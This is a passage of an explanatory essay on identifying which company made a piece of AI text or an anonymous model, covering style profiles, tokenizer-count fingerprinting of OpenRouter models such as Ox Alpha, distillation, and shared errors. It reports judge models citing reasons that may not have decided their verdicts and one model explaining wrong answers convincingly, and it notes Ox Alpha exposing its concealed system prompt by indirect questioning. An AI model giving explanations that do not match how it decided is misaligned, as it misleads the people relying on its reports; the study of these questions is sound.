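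The assigned role evidently did little to hide the models' habits. GPT-5.2, for example, used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in almost all its analyses. The experiment measured only recognition, not whether a model treats a peer differently after recognising its style. The four models came from four different companies, so examples might help less in separating two successive versions of Claude.

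Claude correctly identified 79% of its own analyses, compared with 62% of GPT-5.2's and 44% of Mistral's, which Dietrich took as tentative evidence that it recognises itself. But it also identified 97% of Gemini's, which suggests that some styles are easier to identify. The larger study supports this explanation, since Opus 5.5 attributed only 84% of its own texts to Anthropic, its lowest score for any of the 13 models from the three big companies.

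### The writing profiles

Because the judges had to list their evidence, Desai and colleagues could collect the features that each judge associated with each laboratory. They used Opus 5.5 to sort hundreds of thousands of these observations into recurring cues, then kept the cues that a judge cited much more often for one laboratory than for any other. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon gave broadly similar descriptions:

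| Laboratory | Content and manner | Punctuation and layout |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aphorisms and clipped dialogue in stories, cautious claims in news, gaps in the evidence pointed out and left unfilled | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the "and" in a list, one-line paragraphs in stories |
| Anthropic | Dry wit, quiet endings that recall the opening, fair treatment of opposing views | Spaces around dashes |
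| Google | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, invented sources and quotations in news | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, italics for emphasis |

The details in the right-hand column are more like Morelli's ears and fingernails. Few readers notice whether a quotation mark is curly, and its shape has nothing to do with the text's subject. Fable 5.2 attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash partly because of its short, dramatic closing sentences, but said that these habits could fit several models and that the mixed apostrophes were much more specific to Gemini. Such marks are fragile evidence because a word processor can automatically make all the quotation marks curly.

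Ordinary stylometry suggests that the differences between the laboratories are real. The researchers measured how often each model used the 150 most common words, along with 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and layout, and then calculated the average difference between every pair of models. In stories, news and opinion pieces alike, each Claude, GPT or Gemini model was closest to another model from the same laboratory.

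That result also raises a doubt about the profiles. As with Hamilton and Madison, much of the difference between the laboratories' models may be in how often they use very common words, which judges are unlikely to list as an observation.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A language model that lists dry wit and spaced dashes before it answers "Claude" may be citing details for a judgement it reached in another way. Friedländer suspected Morelli of doing the same. The prompt makes the model write its reasons first, but this does not prove the answer depends on them. A better test is to change the feature it cites and see whether the answer changes.

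Desai and colleagues ran one such test, on detection rather than attribution. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts by people, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the writing was older than modern AI. The researchers took 190 documents that mention a year, changed every year to 2026 and asked again. Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on the prose for four documents, the same number as when it judged the unchanged texts twice. The test is small, because at its usual rate Opus 5.5 would have cited a date for only about 20 of these documents, but more verdicts should have changed if the dates had decided those cases. The dates did affect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed its verdict on who had supplied the ideas for 30 documents, 29 of them from human to AI.

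Another way to test the reasons a model gives is to check whether it does as well when it isn't asked for them. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol about 5,500 documents and compared a prompt that only defined the terms with one that also required structured observations. For texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, requiring observations raised Sol's accuracy about the source of the ideas from 84% to 95%. Across all the documents, its accuracy about who had written the prose hardly changed, at 88.8% without the observations and 88.5% with them. Writing out the evidence therefore seems to help with a question that needs some thought, but not with judging style. However, Sol can reason before it answers, so it may have made similar observations with either prompt.

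The judges also agreed more about the verdict than about what decided it. Desai and colleagues compared the explanations of Opus 5.5, Sol and Argon in pairs, again for detection. Each pair gave the same verdict on the prose for 96% or 97% of the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the evidence they cited overlapped by 0.74 to 0.81, but the factors they called decisive overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.68. When a text contains many signs of AI, several may each be enough for a verdict, so naming one as decisive is somewhat arbitrary. Even full agreement would not prove that the reasons were real, because all three models could have learned the same well-known list of AI habits from the web.

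The evidence is mixed on whether human experts rely only on the clues they can name. Russell and colleagues paid their experts to write down the clues they used, then told o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. The experts' majority vote still identified all 30 articles, while GPT-4o, given the same written guide, identified only one. The articles still contained some of the listed clues, but the experts also noticed unlisted ones, such as the frequent use of "Dr." and "Prof." before names, so their skill evidently went beyond the list. One of the five experts, however, seems to have relied on exactly the clue they had named. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and called nearly all the o1-pro articles human once they contained plenty of both.

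A model can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts in the attribution test and was right about 14% of them. It listed features and quotations each time, as the better judges did, but it found the traits it attributed to GPT more often in other laboratories' texts than in GPT's own.

The reason a model gives for naming an author can be useful even if it isn't what led the model to its answer, as long as other people can check it. For example, they could count how often Gemini, Claude and GPT mix curly and straight quotation marks in texts of known origin.

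## Identifying anonymous models: Hunter Alpha, Ox Alpha and Omen Alpha

AI companies sometimes release a model without saying who made it. Many of these models appear on OpenRouter, a platform that lets programmers use many companies' models through one account. Users try the new model, argue about who made it, and often find out within weeks. These releases are a useful test of attribution because guesses can eventually be checked. The test is hard because no classifier has trained on the new model's outputs, and its maker may be a company nobody has considered.

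OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have all tested models in this way, according to 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. It explains the recent Chinese examples mainly as marketing. Programmers abroad may ignore a release from a company they barely know, but many will try a free model with a mysterious name. Four of the anonymous models that appeared on OpenRouter in 2026 now have known makers:

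| Name on OpenRouter | Month | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | GLM-5, from Z.ai |
| Hunter Alpha | March | MiMo-V2-Pro, from Xiaomi |
| Elephant Alpha | April | Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI |
| Ox Alpha | August | GLM-5.3-Flash, from Z.ai |

GLM is Z.ai's model family. The company used to be called Zhipu AI, and many people still use that name.

### Hunter Alpha and the model people expected

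Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March 2026, while developers were waiting for DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's earlier models had set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, and The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* describes great interest in the next one. Hunter Alpha was powerful and anonymous, so it looked like a secret test of V4.

People had several reasons for thinking Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek. It reportedly had about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which seemed to fit DeepSeek's ambitions. Some developers also relied on its style of reasoning. In a Reuters story that LexisNexis reposted as *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, the model's replies to Reuters described it as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and said its training data ran to May 2025.

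Most of this evidence could not distinguish DeepSeek from its Chinese competitors. A model from Xiaomi or Alibaba could describe itself the same way, so the likelihood ratio for DeepSeek over either company is close to 1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had already released a trillion-parameter model in 2025. The May 2025 cutoff would fit any developer that stopped collecting data then.

One argument against DeepSeek led to another wrong answer. The website Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) pointed out that the same anonymous OpenRouter account had earlier released Pony Alpha, which turned out to be Z.ai's, and suggested that Hunter Alpha might therefore be Z.ai's next model, GLM-6. OpenRouter probably used that account for anonymous models from any company, in which case it was no evidence of the maker.

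A week after the model appeared, the phone and electric car maker Xiaomi revealed that it was an internal test version of MiMo-V2-Pro. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* reports that a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, led the team. That might explain some of the resemblance, but models from unrelated teams can also write alike if they learn from similar text.

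Developers had been hoping for V4, and they took evidence that was merely compatible with that hope as confirmation. Bredius made a somewhat similar mistake with the *Supper at Emmaus*, when he had been hoping for an early religious Vermeer.

### Counting tokens

A month earlier, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) had used a better method, working out Pony Alpha's tokenizer from token counts. AI services usually charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each request contained. The tester cannot see where the tokenizer split the text, but the total is often enough to identify the tokenizer, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of pieces. For example, some split a long number into single digits, while others group up to three digits together, so a twelve-digit number becomes either twelve tokens or four.

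The procedure is simple:

1. Send a short base prompt that ends in a line break, and note how many input tokens the service reports. Suppose it is 86.
2. Send the same prompt again with a test string after the line break. Suppose the total is now 115.
3. Subtract. The test string accounts for 115 − 86 = 29 tokens.
4. Run the same string through tokenizers that developers have published, and see which of them also split it into 29.
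5. Repeat with other kinds of string, such as rare words, computer code and text in several languages.

The subtraction is necessary because the service may add a hidden system prompt to every request. If the hidden text takes h tokens and the user's text x takes t(x), the reported total is h + t(x). The tester doesn't know h, but h is the same in both requests, so it cancels out. The line break helps keep the end of the base prompt and the start of the test string from merging into a single token.

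The 29 comes from a real test of Ox Alpha, but the totals of 86 and 115 are invented. AI普瑞斯's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) reports that a user compared ten models on eleven test strings. One string of numbers took 29 tokens in both Ox Alpha and GLM, but 98 in DeepSeek. Ox Alpha matched GLM on all eleven strings, and no other developer's model matched it on more than four.

If an unrelated tokenizer had a 4 in 11 chance of matching Ox Alpha's on each string, and the strings were independent, it would match on all eleven with probability (4/11)^11, or about 1 in 70,000. The strings are not fully independent, since two tokenizers that treat digits alike will tend to agree on every number. Even so, a perfect score on varied strings is hard to explain unless the two models have the same or very similar vocabularies.

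### Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026, free for a week, and accepted text, images and video. Some people soon suspected Xiaomi because it had made Hunter Alpha. Others suspected Google because some of its employees had started posting vague hints, according to DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*.

Questioning Ox Alpha did not reveal which model it was. DEJAN asked it how many words were in the previous message, and in its visible reasoning the model copied out its hidden system prompt to count them. The prompt told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation.

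李's article *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* reports the most thorough tests, which the independent researcher Ben Davis ran. Davis sent 25 different prompts to Ox Alpha and to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Ox Alpha's token count was higher by exactly 75 every time. A different tokenizer would have produced a gap that varied with the prompt, so the constant gap suggests that the two models share a tokenizer and that Ox Alpha's input includes a fixed piece of hidden text. The system prompt that DEJAN found has 56 words, which with punctuation would be roughly 75 tokens, so it probably accounts for most or all of the gap.

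Davis thought the video evidence was even stronger. A model that accepts video also turns it into tokens, and developers differ in how their software picks frames from the clip and resizes them. On four controlled clips, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, an existing Z.ai model. Both used about 147 tokens per second of video regardless of the frame rate and adjusted the count to the resolution of each frame. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max gave clearly different results. So did GLM-4.6V, an older Z.ai model, so video token counts can distinguish two generations of models from the same developer.

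Other evidence from the same tests was weaker. Ox Alpha and GLM-5V did not accept audio, whereas MiMo v2.5 did, but any developer can switch off audio for a test. Ox Alpha also used about 1.3 emojis per thousand characters, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. This is evidence against those three, but it does not distinguish GLM from Qwen, because their models use emojis at similar rates.

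DEJAN tried a broader comparison of style using gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files. Gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references. If two texts share many phrases, compressing them together saves more space than if they share few. With C(x) for the compressed size of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the usual measure of distance is

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y).

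Suppose a sample of Ox Alpha's text and a sample from one candidate each compress to 10,000 bytes. If they compress to 16,000 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. If a second candidate's sample also compresses to 10,000 bytes alone but to 18,000 with Ox Alpha's, the distance is 0.8, so the first candidate is the better match. The method needs no training, but a shared subject can lower the distance just as a shared habit can, so all the candidates should answer the same questions. DEJAN's comparison pointed to GLM.

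Most guesses pointed to China, as the technology site tbreak noted at the time, but not everyone who studied the tokenizer concluded that Z.ai had made the model. The technology news site SiliconANGLE mentions an analysis that pointed to cl100k_base, a vocabulary published by OpenAI. AI普瑞斯 reports that one tokenizer error supposedly matched Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5.

Shared tokens may explain the OpenAI reading. GLM-4's developers wrote in their 2024 technical report that they built its vocabulary by merging new tokens with those of OpenAI's cl100k_base. If the GLM-5 models inherited that vocabulary, a few test strings in plain English could fit OpenAI's tokenizer about as well as Z.ai's. Chinese strings would distinguish the two much better. A match on several strings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems unless the tester chose strings on which the candidates differ.

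On 27 August Z.ai said it had developed Ox Alpha, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). OpenRouter's page for the model, *Ox Alpha* (2026), now identifies it as GLM-5.3-Flash and lists Z.ai as its developer and operator. Davis had claimed to be 99% sure, correctly, that it belonged to the GLM-5 series.

The exact model was harder to guess. 李 thought the evidence pointed to Z.ai's next multimodal flagship, but developers usually give the name "Flash" to a smaller, faster version. Expectations may have been high partly because Ox Alpha solved 8 of 10 tasks in a programming benchmark, compared with a 62% success rate for GLM-5.3. That is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 62% would solve eight or more of ten tasks about a fifth of the time.

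### What a matching tokenizer leaves open

A token count shows which vocabulary a service uses, but identifying the company behind it requires other facts. davedean argued that developers tend to have their own tokenizers and keep them for a long time. This is often true, but it also means that the method cannot distinguish one version from the next. In February, davedean could not tell whether Pony Alpha was "GLM-4.8" or "GLM-5", names that were only guesses at the time.

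Matching token counts also leave the developer uncertain, because Z.ai has published the trained parameters of many GLM models together with their tokenizers. Another company could adapt one of these models, rename it and run it on its own computers without changing the token counts. It could also train a new model from scratch with the GLM vocabulary. If Z.ai makes nine in ten of the new models that use this vocabulary, then without other evidence, even a match on every string leaves a one in ten chance that somebody else made the model.

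SiliconANGLE quoted the programmer unclecode as saying, "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity." In unclecode's tests, Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of nine measures, including all four token counts. No other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of those counts. Ox Alpha turned out to be a relative of GLM-5.3 rather than the same model, so the three mismatches are not a serious objection to attributing it to Z.ai.

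Evidence about who runs a model has to come from the service that hosts it. OpenRouter publishes which settings each service lets users change, such as how randomly the model picks its tokens. According to AI普瑞斯, GLM-5.3 and Ox Alpha offered the same unusually restricted set, which earlier GLM models had not used. Z.ai had introduced it for GLM-5.3 only two days before Ox Alpha appeared. An outside company running an adapted GLM would have had little reason to copy the restrictions so quickly, so the match was useful evidence that Z.ai ran Ox Alpha. It would be weaker evidence if many services offered the same settings.

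### Asking questions that separate the candidates

An investigator who has only a finished text has to hope that it contains a tell. With access to the model, the investigator can ask questions that the candidate models are likely to answer differently, and repeat them as often as necessary.

One such question asks for a random number from 1 to 100. Chatbots tend to repeat the same few answers. In an informal experiment in 2024, engineers at the data company Gramener found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 47, Claude 3 Haiku favoured 42 and Gemini favoured 72. The models learned from human writing, in which some numbers seem more random than others and some are famous, as 42 is from Douglas Adams's novels.

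A single answer says little, but the evidence grows quickly. Suppose one candidate answers "42" in 40% of new conversations and another in 10%, and the anonymous model answers "42" in 9 conversations out of 20. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first candidate is

(0.4/0.1)^9 × (0.6/0.9)^11 ≈ 3,000 to 1.

Multiplying is safer here than it was for the Federalist papers because each conversation starts afresh with the same question, so the rate should stay the same. The investigator must measure both candidates' rates under the same conditions as the anonymous model's, since a system prompt or a different randomness setting could change them. A model's most common answer can also change when the developer updates it. If both candidates usually answer 42, the investigator needs a different question to distinguish them.

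Glitch tokens are another target for active questioning. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection may hardly appear in the second, for example because the developer filtered it out. The vocabulary then contains a token that almost never appeared in the model's training, so the model cannot handle it properly. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found many such tokens in OpenAI's models. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a prolific Reddit poster. When asked to repeat it, a version of GPT-3 answered "distribute".

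A model's mistake on a glitch token depends on both its vocabulary and its training, so in principle it can separate two models that share a tokenizer. If a string confuses the anonymous model in the same odd way as one candidate, and is harmless in every other vocabulary, it can be very strong evidence. But developers can remove glitch tokens once they become public, and a successor trained on more examples of the string may handle it well. The reported tokenizer error that pointed to MiMo 2.5 in the Ox Alpha case shows the risk of relying on a single oddity.

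LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese described in 2024, identifies a model by sending it a short series of prompts chosen because models answer them differently. These include questions about the model's name or training, dangerous or ethical subjects that show how the model refuses or hedges, and deliberately malformed prompts, such as a greeting in several languages at once. A trained network then compares the combination of answers with those of known models. With eight prompts, the researchers identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when the models had unknown system prompts or random sampling settings.

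Modarres and colleagues needed a few hundred words of ordinary text to reach about 50% accuracy with eight candidates, though their texts had been paraphrased and stripped. The comparison is only rough, but it makes sense that a well-chosen question provides more evidence than text written for another purpose. LLMmap still has the open-set problem. An unreleased model is not among the known ones, so the best match can at most be a related model, and the 95% accuracy figure does not apply.

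### How the clues compared

Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha allow a rough ranking of the evidence, starting with what worked best:

| Evidence | How it fared | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for video | Right about Ox Alpha, and separated it from an older Z.ai model | Only works if the model accepts video |
| Token counts for many varied strings | Right about Ox Alpha in several tests | Others read the tokenizer wrongly; cannot show the version |
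| Settings of the service | Right about Ox Alpha | Other services may offer the same settings |
| Style of writing or reasoning | Right about Ox Alpha, misleading for Hunter Alpha | Different developers' models can share a style |
| Size, abilities and training cutoff | Fitted several developers | Competitors build similar models at similar times |
| Who made the previous anonymous model | Wrong for both | Many companies use the same platform |
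| The model's description of itself | No help for either | A system prompt can dictate the answer |

Two cases are a small sample, and people may be more likely to publish and repeat tests that gave a clear answer. The order of the middle rows could easily change with the next few models. The gap between the top and the bottom is more convincing, because token counts are exact, anyone can check them against a published tokenizer, and a developer who wants to stay anonymous may not think to disguise them. A developer could still disguise them, for instance by having the service report counts from another tokenizer.

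The three best kinds of evidence are also unavailable to someone who has only a text. An anonymous letter doesn't come with the prompt's token count or a list of the service's settings, so style is often the only evidence left. The success with Ox Alpha is therefore encouraging for people who can query a model, but it doesn't make attribution from a finished text more reliable.

### Omen Alpha

Omen Alpha appeared on 4 September 2026, soon after Z.ai said Ox Alpha was its model. It was available through OpenCode Go, a $10 monthly subscription to models for OpenCode, a tool for programming with AI agents. It accepted text and images and could handle up to 500,000 tokens at a time, about half of Ox Alpha's limit.

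The main clue to the model's maker was a file path on OpenCode's data page that placed it under "zhipu", Z.ai's old name. IT之家's *匿名AI模型再现* (2026) reported this the next day. Users concluded that the model was a new GLM, perhaps another in the GLM-5 series.

A file path records where something came from, so it could be better evidence than any habit of the model, depending on how the name got there. Somebody at OpenCode who had arranged to offer the model would probably know who supplied it, and might have forgotten to hide the name. If whoever filed it was only repeating users' guesses, the path is no further evidence. Official records can also be wrong, as the label on the *Sleeping Venus* in Dresden was.

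Ox Alpha came from Z.ai, which made it only slightly more tempting to guess that Omen Alpha did too. The same reasoning had suggested Z.ai for Hunter Alpha in March, because Pony Alpha was Z.ai's, and Xiaomi for Ox Alpha in August, because Hunter Alpha was Xiaomi's. Both guesses were wrong. Token counts would be a better check. Omen Alpha accepts images, so testers could compare its token counts for pictures with those of Z.ai's other models. IT之家's report contains users' guesses but no confirmation from Z.ai, so Omen Alpha cannot yet be counted as a correct identification from the file path.

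## Models that write like the models they were trained on

Many wrong attributions of AI text go to the same few models. Ko and colleagues' system classed nearly all the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo as Claude's, and Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed most of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Mistakes are unavoidable when the true source isn't among the candidates, but that doesn't explain why so many of them go to one particular model. One possible reason is that the misidentified model learned to write partly from the model it is mistaken for.

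### How a student picks up its teacher's habits

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which laboratories use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

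At each token, the training procedure gives the student a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher starts 6% of its sentences with "however", and the student gives the word a probability of 2% there. Counting only whether a sentence starts with "however", the student's average penalty per sentence is

−0.06 ln 0.02 − 0.94 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.254.

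If the student raises its probability to 6%, the penalty falls to about 0.227, the lowest possible value. The calculation is the same for a favourite adverb as for a correct step in a proof, so the student tends to learn both.

Developers can also pass on another model's habits unintentionally, by collecting training data from web pages where people have posted chatbots' answers. These answers may have little effect on overall word frequencies. If 5% of a collection came from a model that starts 6% of its sentences with "however", and the rest had a rate of 2%, the combined rate would be only 2.2%. But a model learns which words tend to follow a given context, and chatbots may have written a much larger share of the pages that look like a user's question followed by a helpful answer. A new model could therefore sound like ChatGPT in conversation even if its developer never used ChatGPT.

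In the first of two experiments, Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues, all written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. If the classifier is equally accurate on both models, it was originally about 28 times as likely to name a model when that model wrote the text as when the other did. After the training, it was only 1.5 times as likely.

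The second experiment reversed the arrangement by training two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the answers a model trained on affected its style much more than the base model did. These were small models with a single teacher each. A commercial model goes through much more training, so its inherited habits may be fainter.

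A resemblance between two models does not show which one learned from the other. Establishing that also takes release dates and training records. When Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the candidates, their classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Microsoft's Phi-4. ChatGPT can't have learned them from Phi-4, which came out months later. Phi-4's developers trained it on a lot of synthetic text and named an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4, as its teacher. The classifier also attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, perhaps because both models resemble ChatGPT.

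### New models that resemble Claude and GPT

The wrong answers in the attribution test by Desai and colleagues followed a pattern. The three best judges, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each attributed at least 89% of the texts by two new open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. They attributed most texts by four other new models to GPT. The researchers compared these mistakes with public reports of distillation:

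| Model | Developer | Usually mistaken for | Reported teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Claude | Claude, according to Anthropic |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Claude | Claude, according to Anthropic |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | GPT | Claude, according to Anthropic; GPT-5, according to a US government advisory |
| MiniMax M3 and M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | GPT | Claude, according to Anthropic; GPT-5, according to the same advisory |
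| Grok 4.7 | xAI | GPT | OpenAI's models, "partly", according to Elon Musk's testimony in court |

The reports concern the companies, and not always these particular versions.

A judge may also answer "Claude" because it can't identify the true source and defaults to a familiar laboratory. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the open-weight texts that the judges attributed to Claude, because the judges cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three judges found the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also cited endings that recall the opening, and Argon cited spaces around dashes. The judges found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models.

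Fable 5.2 mostly didn't find Claude's traits in the other texts it wrongly attributed to Claude, so it probably wasn't just looking for traits to justify its answer. It could also recognize Moonshot's earlier style, since it named the right laboratory for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6. If K3 had kept that style, Fable 5.2 should have attributed its texts to an older Kimi, just as it attributed texts by new models from the big three companies to those companies' older models. A separate stylometric analysis found the same shifts towards Claude and GPT, even after the researchers removed a dense style that recent models share. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 probably write like Claude, and distillation is a likely reason.

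The other cases fit this pattern less well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Alibaba's campaign as the largest Anthropic has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Yet Qwen3.8 Max reads like GPT. The campaign mainly targeted programming and long tasks, and a model can learn those from Claude but learn to write stories or news from another source. So if one kind of text lacks a teacher model's habits of style, that is weak evidence that the developer didn't use that teacher. MiniMax's models also seem to have changed, from resembling Claude in Ko and colleagues' test to resembling GPT in this one, though the two tests used different methods and candidates.

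The size of a resemblance between two models matters more for attribution than its cause. Fable 5.2 correctly attributes nearly all of Claude's texts, but if it also attributes at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, an answer of "Claude" favours Claude over Kimi K3 by only about 1.1 to 1. That answer is still strong evidence against Gemini. Imitation can also be deliberate. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting a text can often shift its attribution to a chosen model.

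### Models that name the wrong maker

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Świstak (2026), in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, a Polish programmer's guide to recognising models, put the question to many of them through OpenRouter without a system prompt. Most gave the right company, but several did not:

| Model | What it called itself |
|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan | Gemini, from Google |
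| Qwen 2.5 72B, from Alibaba | Claude, from Anthropic |
| Magnum v4 72B, from a group of volunteers | Claude, from Anthropic |
| Aion 3.0 Mini, from Aion Labs | DeepSeek |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B, from Microsoft | LLaMA, from Meta, and then Claude in the same output |

These are single answers, and the same model might give another name if asked again. Even models that named the right company could get the version wrong, as when Gemini 3.8 Flash called itself Gemini 3.7 Flash.

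A language model answers a question about which company trained it by producing likely text, as it does for any other question, because it has no built-in way to look up the answer. Developers usually include examples in post-training that teach a model its name. If there are too few, the model may give the name its training data most often connects with an AI assistant. A distilled student can also learn its teacher's name directly if the developer doesn't remove answers in which the teacher introduces itself.

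Magnum shows how hard it is to tell why a model calls itself by the wrong name. Its developers wanted to reproduce the prose of Claude 3, so it might have learned to call itself Claude from Claude's texts. But they built it by adapting Qwen 2.5 72B, which also called itself Claude in Świstak's test. Magnum may therefore have inherited the name from Qwen, which may have learned it from Claude's outputs or from web pages that quote them.

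A correct name is also weak evidence. A system prompt can dictate the answer, as Ox Alpha's did, and a developer who distils Claude can use a single search-and-replace to change "Claude" to its own product's name throughout the training data. Removing Claude's dry wit would be much harder. If a model spontaneously gives the wrong name, that is still worth following up because it suggests that text containing that name reached the training data, but it doesn't show how the text got there or how much of it there was.

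### Shared mistakes as evidence of descent

Most ancient texts survive only in copies of copies, and scholars have long used the mistakes in them to work out which copy descends from which. If two manuscripts share a strange error, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost copy that contained it. Shared correct wording is weaker evidence, because both scribes may have copied accurately. The German classicist Paul Maas set out the conditions for this in 1927. An error links two manuscripts only if two scribes would be unlikely to make it independently. Skipping a line between two lines that end in the same word is poor evidence, because scribes often did that.

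Different language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If models had picked wrong options at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict, including pairs from unrelated companies.

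Related models agreed more often, but not by much. On the first leaderboard, a typical pair with different developers and designs gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture added 7.6. A pair related in both ways would therefore agree about 54% of the time, so agreement on one wrong answer favours such a pair over an unrelated one by about 1.4 to 1. Multiplying that ratio over thousands of questions would give odds that are far too strong, because some unrelated pairs agree unusually often throughout.

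Accuracy is one reason models make the same mistakes. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. Good models may choose the same misleading options. They may also both be marked wrong for the same correct answer when the answer key contains an error. Researchers who rechecked a large sample of MMLU, the leaderboard's question set, estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) groups models into a taxonomy by their correlated errors, but these groups could partly reflect similar ability. A fair test of whether one model descends from another has to compare the pair with unrelated models of about the same accuracy.

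Some matches are too close for that explanation. Two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. Both models missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and their wrong answers differed on only about four. An average pair would have differed on more than 1,200. The two names may refer to nearly the same model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both.

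Mistakes in free text can be better evidence than wrong choices on a multiple-choice test, because there are many more ways to go wrong. For example, programmers download ready-made software, called packages, by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found about 440,000 references to nonexistent packages, with about 205,000 different names. Each name appeared only about twice on average, so few of them can have been common to many models. Many were also too consistent to be random slips, since 43% of the invented names the researchers checked appeared every time when they repeated the same prompts ten times.

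An invented name can therefore be both habitual and rare, but some names are easy to guess, and sharing one of those is weaker evidence that one model was trained on another's output. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado found that models were recommending a package called "huggingface-cli". The mistake is natural because a real tool has that name but comes in a package with a different name. Suppose a student trained on a teacher's code has a 50% chance of picking up a particular invented name. The student is 250 times as likely as an unrelated model to use the name if 1 in 500 unrelated models would invent it, but only 2.5 times as likely if 1 in 5 would.

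Two models may share even a very odd mistake because they learned it from a common source. Lanyado found instructions to install "huggingface-cli" in one of Alibaba's public code repositories. Two models trained on that page could repeat the error even if neither was trained on the other's output. Liu and colleagues describe a related problem, "independent similarity", in tests of whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. A model trained on a similar dataset can show the same signs.

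Dates can help separate these explanations. If the student and its suspected teacher make the same mistake, common web data is a less likely source when the mistake is absent from both the student's predecessor and public text collected before the student's training. A developer may use several teachers, so the evidence can point to more than one. If both models' parameters are public, comparing them can show that one is an adapted copy of the other. Liu and colleagues note that such comparisons are typically weak after distillation, since a student can learn from the teacher's answers while having its own design and parameters.

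### When a service runs a different model

A text from Kimi may also sound like Claude because Claude wrote it. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic said it counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. It accused DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users who reached its models through certain programming tools.

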